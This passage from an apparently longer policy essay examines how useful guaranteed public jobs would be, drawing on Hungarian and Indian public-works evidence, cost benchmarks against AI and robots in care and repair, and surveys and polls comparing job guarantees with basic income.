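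Councils also had little reason to ask whether a task was worthwhile. Suppose the state spends $20 on a worker's day and the council spends $1. The council gains from any task worth more than $1, even if the country loses $10 after counting the worker's time. Requiring councils to pay part of the cost would discourage the worst projects, but it would also keep workers away from the poorest villages, which have the least money and the most unemployment.

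Official monitoring in the mid-2010s found that only about one in eight people who left the scheme had an ordinary job six months later. Some of them had probably never had much chance of getting one. When firms ran short of workers in 2018, the number of people on public works fell by nearly a fifth, so at least some participants could do ordinary work once employers wanted them. The monotonous work and the pressure to accept it still did harm, because years of clearing ditches gave participants little to show an employer.

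### What makes the work useful

Hungary complicates the usual advice to let local people choose the projects, because the mayors who chose them there were local. In Maharashtra, people gave the highest ratings to projects that users had a say in, and Indian rules require village assemblies to approve the list of projects. The people who will use a project need some control over it, and the workers need to be able to refuse the job without losing their income.

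Governments can easily cut spending on materials, which lets them report more jobs for the same money. India requires at least 60% of spending in each district to go to labour, which prevents contractors from using machines for everything. Maharashtra also applies this minimum in each village or block. A village that needs a culvert may therefore have to offset the cost of cement by building several earth roads that the next monsoon washes away. Applying the minimum across the whole district lets one village build the culvert while another plants trees.

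Programmes save on supervision in the same way. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme in Maharashtra* found that 26 of the 48 audited villages had no worksite supervisors between 2021 and 2024, and that the state had not appointed quality monitors for each district. Supported Work also needed close supervision, by people who understood both painting and the difficulties of someone just out of prison. Such supervisors cost more than the $4,000 per worker that a simple home-care programme might budget.

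Matching people to tasks is harder under a guarantee than in a business, because the programme has to take whoever applies. Supported Work could move someone who read poorly from the library to a painting crew, but a village with only one worksite can't make that kind of switch. A guarantee therefore works better with several small projects of different kinds within reach of each worker, even if one large project would be easier to run.

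Managers also need to be able to remove people who endanger others or persistently fail to turn up. Supported Work dismissed or transferred unsuitable workers, which is one reason crews improved. Under a guarantee, managers can move such workers to simpler tasks or suspend them temporarily. They will use these powers more readily if the workers keep some income, as they would under FitzRoy and Jin's plan.

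A programme also needs to be able to close projects. A firm that makes unwanted furniture goes bankrupt, but a public workshop that makes it can continue for years if its budget depends on how many people it employs. Kemper and Moss thought a useful programme would have to find opportunities that firms and governments had missed, and that many attempts would fail. They wanted its organisation and incentives to make successful projects grow and unsuccessful ones close.

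### When a machine can do the task

In the earlier example of the planning records, AI reduced the value of a typist's work by reducing what a contractor would charge. An auditor should use the machine's full cost as the benchmark, including installation, electricity, checking and the cost of mistakes. If a program drafts tenants' repair reports for 10 cents each but someone has to spend five minutes correcting every report, the auditor should add the cost of that person's time to the 10 cents.

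Most jobs combine tasks that differ in how cheaply a machine can do them. The following prices for an hour's visit to an older person are illustrative:

| Part of the visit | Price from a care agency | Price with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes and arranging appointments, 10 minutes | $5 | $1 |
| Cleaning and laundry, 20 minutes | $10 | $6 |
| Washing, dressing and conversation, 30 minutes | $15 | $15 |
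| Total | $30 | $22 |

A carer who keeps working the old way now produces $22 of value an hour instead of $30. If machines do the notes and laundry and the carer spends the whole hour on personal care, the hour is again worth up to $30, provided the client wants that much attention. The natural-person rule in H.R. 10044 would probably allow this.

Elder care includes housework, and robots that can do it in ordinary homes have begun to reach the market. In October 2025 the company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned for remote human operators to guide it through chores it had not yet learned. At the monthly price, a household that used it for 100 hours a month would pay about $5 an hour. If it worked at a third of a person's speed, the housework a person does in an hour would cost about $15, close to a guaranteed hourly wage before supervision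 costs. Faster robots would lower that cost, so an auditor would have to revise this benchmark for human work every year.

Machines don't necessarily reduce the need for carers. In a 2025 study of Japanese nursing homes, Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that homes with robots employed more care workers and had less difficulty keeping them. Many of the robots monitored residents in bed or helped staff lift them. In a job guarantee, such equipment could allow a 58-year-old former office worker who can't safely lift an adult to do care work.

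*Child care.* An AI tutor can explain fractions to a ten-year-old at almost no cost, so the benchmark for explanations in an after-school club is very low. The benchmark is higher for keeping twelve children safe, settling a quarrel and noticing that one of them hasn't eaten. Nurseries have even less to gain from software, because someone has to pick up a crying two-year-old. Parents must also trust the staff, so a guarantee could not send every applicant to a nursery.

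*Housing repair.* Software can identify damp from photographs, estimate costs and order parts. Fitting insulation in a cramped old roof still takes a person, or a robot that can work in a different awkward space every day. Human contractors are therefore likely to remain the benchmark for physical repairs longer than for office work. Painting and draught-proofing suit novices, judging by Supported Work, but rewiring needs a qualified electrician.

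In conservation work, a robot mower can cut a flat lawn and a drone can survey a forest. If a mower costs $2,000 a season and saves 200 hours of work, a public worker who cuts the same grass does work worth at most $10 an hour. There is no similarly cheap substitute for workers who repair a stone path on a steep hillside. Park managers who want a guaranteed crew to do useful work would send it to the path, though some workers will be fit only for mowing.

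Tcherneva suggests that a former Uber driver could provide community transport. By spring 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were making more than 250,000 paid trips a week in American cities. Where such taxis operate, their fare is the benchmark for the value of the driving. The fare doesn't cover helping a passenger with a walking frame from her armchair to the clinic desk, which may be most of what she needs.

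People also value some help more because it comes from a person. In nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people supportive messages written by AI. Participants rated the same messages as more empathetic when told that a human had written them, and many chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply at once. If a worker in a job guarantee only forwarded AI messages, the help would lose much of that value if clients found out.

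These experiments measured brief text exchanges, so their results may not apply to years of help with bathing and dressing. Some people may prefer a machine for intimate care because it spares them embarrassment, and a bored or rude visitor is worth less than a friendly one. Korinek and Juelfs's "nostalgic jobs" are therefore likely to survive in some homes but not others.

The benchmark causes the most difficulty for office workers displaced by AI. A former bookkeeper is best at bookkeeping, where the machine's price is likely to be lowest, and has no training for work with a higher benchmark, such as care or path repair. A charity that needs someone to find out why a confused tenant hasn't paid the rent could use the bookkeeper's experience and a human presence, but such posts are harder to create in large numbers than ditch-clearing jobs.

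A pilot could measure how much older people value a visit from a person over a machine. Suppose an hour's visit costs the programme $15 more than providing the machine. Staff could offer older people a choice between the visit and the machine plus $15 in cash. Those who chose the visit would value it at least $15 more than the machine. If most took the machine and the cash, the visits would be make-work unless they brought large benefits to the workers.

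## Surveys: what people want from work and from the state

Researchers can also ask people who might apply for guaranteed work to choose between the job and the cash. Their answers are evidence about *v* in the make-work test, the value of working to the worker apart from the wage.

### Unemployed people in Austria

The most direct comparison comes from a telephone survey of 1,215 people without work in Austria, which Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, analysed. Interviewers spoke to them between May and July 2021 and described two policies in random order:

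- Under the job guarantee, anyone unemployed for more than a year could choose to take a publicly funded job in nonprofit work in their own municipality or district.
- Under the basic income, everyone living in Austria would receive a monthly payment whether or not they worked and whatever they owned. Existing social benefits would end.

The interviewer quoted each respondent €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000 a month after tax, chosen at random, and used the same figure for both policies. The lowest amount was about the average unemployment benefit. The middle one was a low wage, and a third of full-time workers earned less than the highest.

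| Monthly payment | Support job guarantee | Support basic income | Support both | Would accept a guaranteed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 47% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 70% | 84% |

The share who would take a guaranteed job doubled once the pay rose clearly above the average benefit. The next €500 had a much smaller effect. Out of 100 unemployed people, 69 would accept at €1,500 a month and 84 at €2,000, so the monthly wage bill would rise from €103,500 to €168,000. That is an increase of €4,300 for each of the 15 extra workers, because the other 69 would get a raise too.

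A third of respondents would have taken the job at €1,000, although someone on the average benefit would have gained very little money. This suggests that some valued the work itself, but it is not a clean measure of *v*, because people with lower benefits were more willing to accept (someone on €600 a month would have gained €400) and the interviewers did not specify the hours.

Support for the job guarantee was on average 22 percentage points higher than for the basic income. Part of that gap may have nothing to do with work, because the basic income would have ended existing benefits and the job guarantee would not. An unemployed person already receiving €1,000 would have gained nothing from the lowest basic income payment, and a parent might have lost family allowance as well. Lehner accepts that the survey can compare the two policies only as whole packages. A fairer test would be to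 offer the long-term unemployed either the job or the same money on the same terms.

Few people saw the job guarantee and the basic income as alternatives. At every payment level, no more than 6% supported the basic income but not the job guarantee, and a majority supported both at the two higher levels.

The strongest predictors of willingness to take a guaranteed job were the prestige of a person's last occupation and the size of their benefits. People from more prestigious occupations were less willing, which is discouraging for a programme meant to help displaced office workers. People in poor health were more willing, so a guarantee would need plenty of light or adaptable work. People who had been unemployed longer were less willing, because they had grown used to life without a job or because people who turn down such jobs stay unemployed longer.

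Only about a quarter of the respondents had been out of work for a year or more, so most were not yet eligible for the job they were asked about.

### Who would leave work for a guaranteed income

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. It asked those with jobs whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, keeping benefits such as health cover and a pension. The offer then rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%.

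Just over half of respondents would have left for 80% of their salary, and about three-quarters for 100%. A fifth refused even 120%. The refusal rate was 29% in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates in office jobs, and 16% to 18% in the other three countries.

These answers can be put in terms of the make-work test. A worker who earns $60,000 and would leave for exactly 80% of it would give up $12,000 a year to stop working. The value of their time (*c*) therefore exceeds the non-financial rewards of their job (*v*) by $12,000, or nearly $6 an hour in a full-time job. If a worker on the same salary refuses 120%, *v* exceeds *c* by at least as much. The answers suggest that most people value their time more than these non-financial rewards, even though 81% told Jacobs they were satisfied with their job.

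Jacobs also asked people how much various features of work mattered to them, and sorted 6,224 respondents into four groups by main motive. The last column of the table shows what they planned to do if they lost their job and received a basic income. They could choose more than one activity.

| Main motive | Share of workers | Median offer needed to quit | Refused 120% | Plans without the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
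| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 79% would turn to leisure or travel |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% would volunteer or care for others, 46% would seek work or start a business |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% would seek work or start a business |

The four motives were spread fairly evenly across income groups, and between office workers and manual or service workers, so a government could not assume it knew why people work from their income or type of job.

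People motivated by status would leave their jobs for the least money, but over half of them would then look for other work or start a business. Jacobs suggests they would use the income as a safety net while they tried for something more prestigious. A guaranteed job that their neighbours looked down on would have little appeal for them.

The differences between the groups are modest. After adjusting for income, occupation, age and other characteristics, Jacobs estimates that people motivated by purpose need about 2 to 6 percentage points more of their salary to quit than those motivated by pay, or roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a $60,000 salary.

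The plans to volunteer and care for others affect the value of a guaranteed job. Suppose a former teacher would spend 10 hours a week helping frail neighbours if she received cash. A guaranteed job that pays her for 30 hours a week of the same help adds only 20 hours.

#### Why attachment to a job is not a wish for a public one

The fifth who refused 120% of their pay to give up their jobs may not want a guaranteed job if AI took theirs. People tend to stay in jobs that suit them and leave those that don't. A nurse who turns down $72,000 to give up a $60,000 job may be attached to nursing, to her colleagues or to a position that took her 15 years to reach. A guaranteed job repairing paths at a basic wage would give her none of these.

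The three-quarters who would quit for their full salary may still have a use for a job guarantee, because they were comparing work with an income that few governments have proposed to pay. Someone who would stop working if paid $60,000 a year might well prefer a $35,000 public job to $15,600 in unemployment benefit. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who have lost their jobs to choose among all the realistic options.

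### What people say and what they do

Respondents in both surveys faced no consequences for their answers. A person imagining life without work may picture the first few months rather than the tenth year, or may doubt that any government would keep paying for decades. A worker who expects the next offer to be higher has a reason to refuse this one. An unemployed person may tell an interviewer that they would accept a job because refusing sounds lazy. In the refugee camp experiment, by contrast, the researchers held people to their choices.

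Surveys can also understate how many people would take a guaranteed job. In the Marienthal pilot, full-time jobs paid about €1,500 a month, and everyone who was offered one accepted it. In the telephone survey, 69% said they would accept a job at that wage. However, the pilot's participants had been out of work for longer than the survey's respondents and had already gone through the pilot's training.

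Jacobs found little sign that workers refused the guaranteed income because they expected their pay to rise. Workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, would accept the lowest offers, and people confident of finding a similar job elsewhere would also accept lower offers.

People who thought AI was likely to replace them also needed less money to quit. The survey cannot show why, but one plausible reason is that a guaranteed income appeals more to people who worry about losing their salary. The same worry could make a guaranteed job more attractive.

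Studies of lottery winners can help check whether people keep working when they no longer need their wages. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies did. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would replace a $60,000 salary for less than seven years, but the average in one of the American studies was $7.2 million.

This appears to contradict the three-quarters of workers who said they would quit for their full salary, but the two groups faced different choices. Lottery winners keep the prize if they keep working, whereas the surveyed workers could have the income only by leaving. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours, which suggests that a good number of people want to work less rather than stop.

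### Unemployment, retirement and choice

Unemployed people and retirees both live without paid work, but they fare very differently. In a Danish study of plant closures that Chan and colleagues describe, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die that year than they would otherwise have been, and their risk was still 11% higher 20 years later. Retirement had little effect on the wellbeing of about 70% of American retirees, and another 25% or so felt worse at first and then recovered.

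Choice explains part of the difference. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they were forced out, by illness or a layoff for example, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire. A study of mothers also found that those at home who wanted a job were worse off than those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. Both findings favour offering work over requiring it.

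In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the best predictor of how they felt, though status, a structured day and a sense of shared purpose also mattered. A guaranteed job that left people struggling to pay the rent would not address the largest source of their distress.

The stigma may weaken when many people are out of work. British research found that unemployment does less psychological harm to people whose partners are also unemployed, or who live in regions where many others of their sex are. If AI displaced workers in only some occupations, they would still live among people with jobs, and the stigma would probably remain.

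Unpaid activity can provide some of the benefits of a job. Older adults who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, and volunteering for more than two hours is linked to only small further gains. Most of these volunteers have pensions and have finished their careers, so the finding may not apply to a 35-year-old. Still, it adds to the case for part-time guaranteed jobs.

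#### Public jobs in the Gulf

The Gulf states come closest to showing what happens when a government provides jobs for most of its citizens. In the United Arab Emirates, about 90% of working citizens were employed in the public sector in 2001. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. But they have also had higher pay, more security and lighter workloads, and any of these could explain the difference, whether or not the work was needed.

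Chan and colleagues link the Gulf's high youth unemployment partly to the appeal of these jobs, since many young citizens preferred waiting for a public job to taking a private one. People queue like this when public jobs are better than private ones and limited in number. A true job guarantee would have no queue, but if it offered similar terms, private employers would lose the same workers immediately.

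The risk of depending on the state became clear after oil prices crashed in 2014. Governments struggled to move people into private firms, and some cut subsidies on necessities and repressed the protests that followed. A job guarantee funded by a tax on a few AI companies would face a similar risk if their revenue fell.

### Polls on jobs and cash

Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

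Two recent polls asked people to choose between jobs and cash. One appears in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck on messages that could help the Democrats. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the other, an international survey by two nonprofits. Two more polls asked about one policy at a time. One is Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026). Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, conducted the other, which The Western Journal reported.

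| Poll | Sample | What people were choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | 6,594 Americans, March 2026 | What government should prioritise after AI job losses: "Creating good-paying jobs", "Providing direct income support" or neither | 54% jobs, 17% income, 15% neither |
| Perrigo | Over 1,000 people worldwide | A world with guaranteed jobs or one with guaranteed income | 52% jobs, 39% income |
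| Verasight | 1,000 American adults, March 2026 | For or against a job for any American who wants one, funded by 5% more income tax on people earning over $200,000 | 65% for, 23% against |
| The Western Journal | American voters | For or against taxing technology companies to pay every American a basic income | 62% for |

The wording of the first poll explains part of its wide gap. It described the jobs as "good-paying" but the money as only enough for people to "meet their basic needs". Creating jobs could also mean subsidising private firms, so the 54% who chose jobs did not necessarily want a public job guarantee. Still, jobs beat cash by 51% to 13% among Trump voters and 57% to 21% among Harris voters, and wording alone is unlikely to produce such large margins.

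In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that favours faster technological change, accuses the pollsters of offering false choices. Its main example is a different question, which set help for displaced workers against profits for technology companies. It also objects that the slides include a campaign advertisement saying AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis.

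The international survey had too few respondents in each country to represent any single one. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, it reached 1,041 people in 64 countries, an average of about 16 in each.

In another poll, Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they still preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. People who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned more towards a basic income, although Democrats have introduced most of the job guarantee proposals in Congress.

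People seem to care whether the work is voluntary. More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty* found that more than eight in ten Democrats and Republicans backed a voluntary, mainly civilian national service scheme, but Americans opposed a mandatory one. It also found that seven times as many Americans preferred to help young people through paid national service as through something like a basic income. A group that promotes national service partnered in the research.

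When pollsters ask about one policy at a time, a basic income gets nearly as much support as a job guarantee (62% versus 65%). The two groups of supporters must overlap, much as they did among unemployed Austrians. In both questions, the pollsters also named someone else who would pay. In an older Gallup poll, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers displaced by AI, but only 46% of those supporters, or about 22% of all respondents, said they would pay higher taxes themselves.

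Support for the job guarantee rose to 75% when Verasight limited the tax to incomes above $1 million, which would raise less money. *Americans (Still) Support a Federal Jobs Guarantee* (2026), published by Jacobin, a socialist magazine that favours the policy, reports average support of 59% across nine polls since 2018, ranging from 46% to 74%. Support was lower when pollsters mentioned guaranteed health care or a high minimum wage. Pressley's resolution and both House bills include one or the other, so the headline figures probably overstate support for the actual proposals.

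A choice between jobs and cash also leaves out policies that workers may like better. In a commentary on a Milken–Harris poll, Fortune (2026) reports support for free training at community colleges, advance notice of layoffs, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. A bookkeeper who can find work in a shop might gain more from wage insurance than from a guaranteed job that pays the same as the shop.
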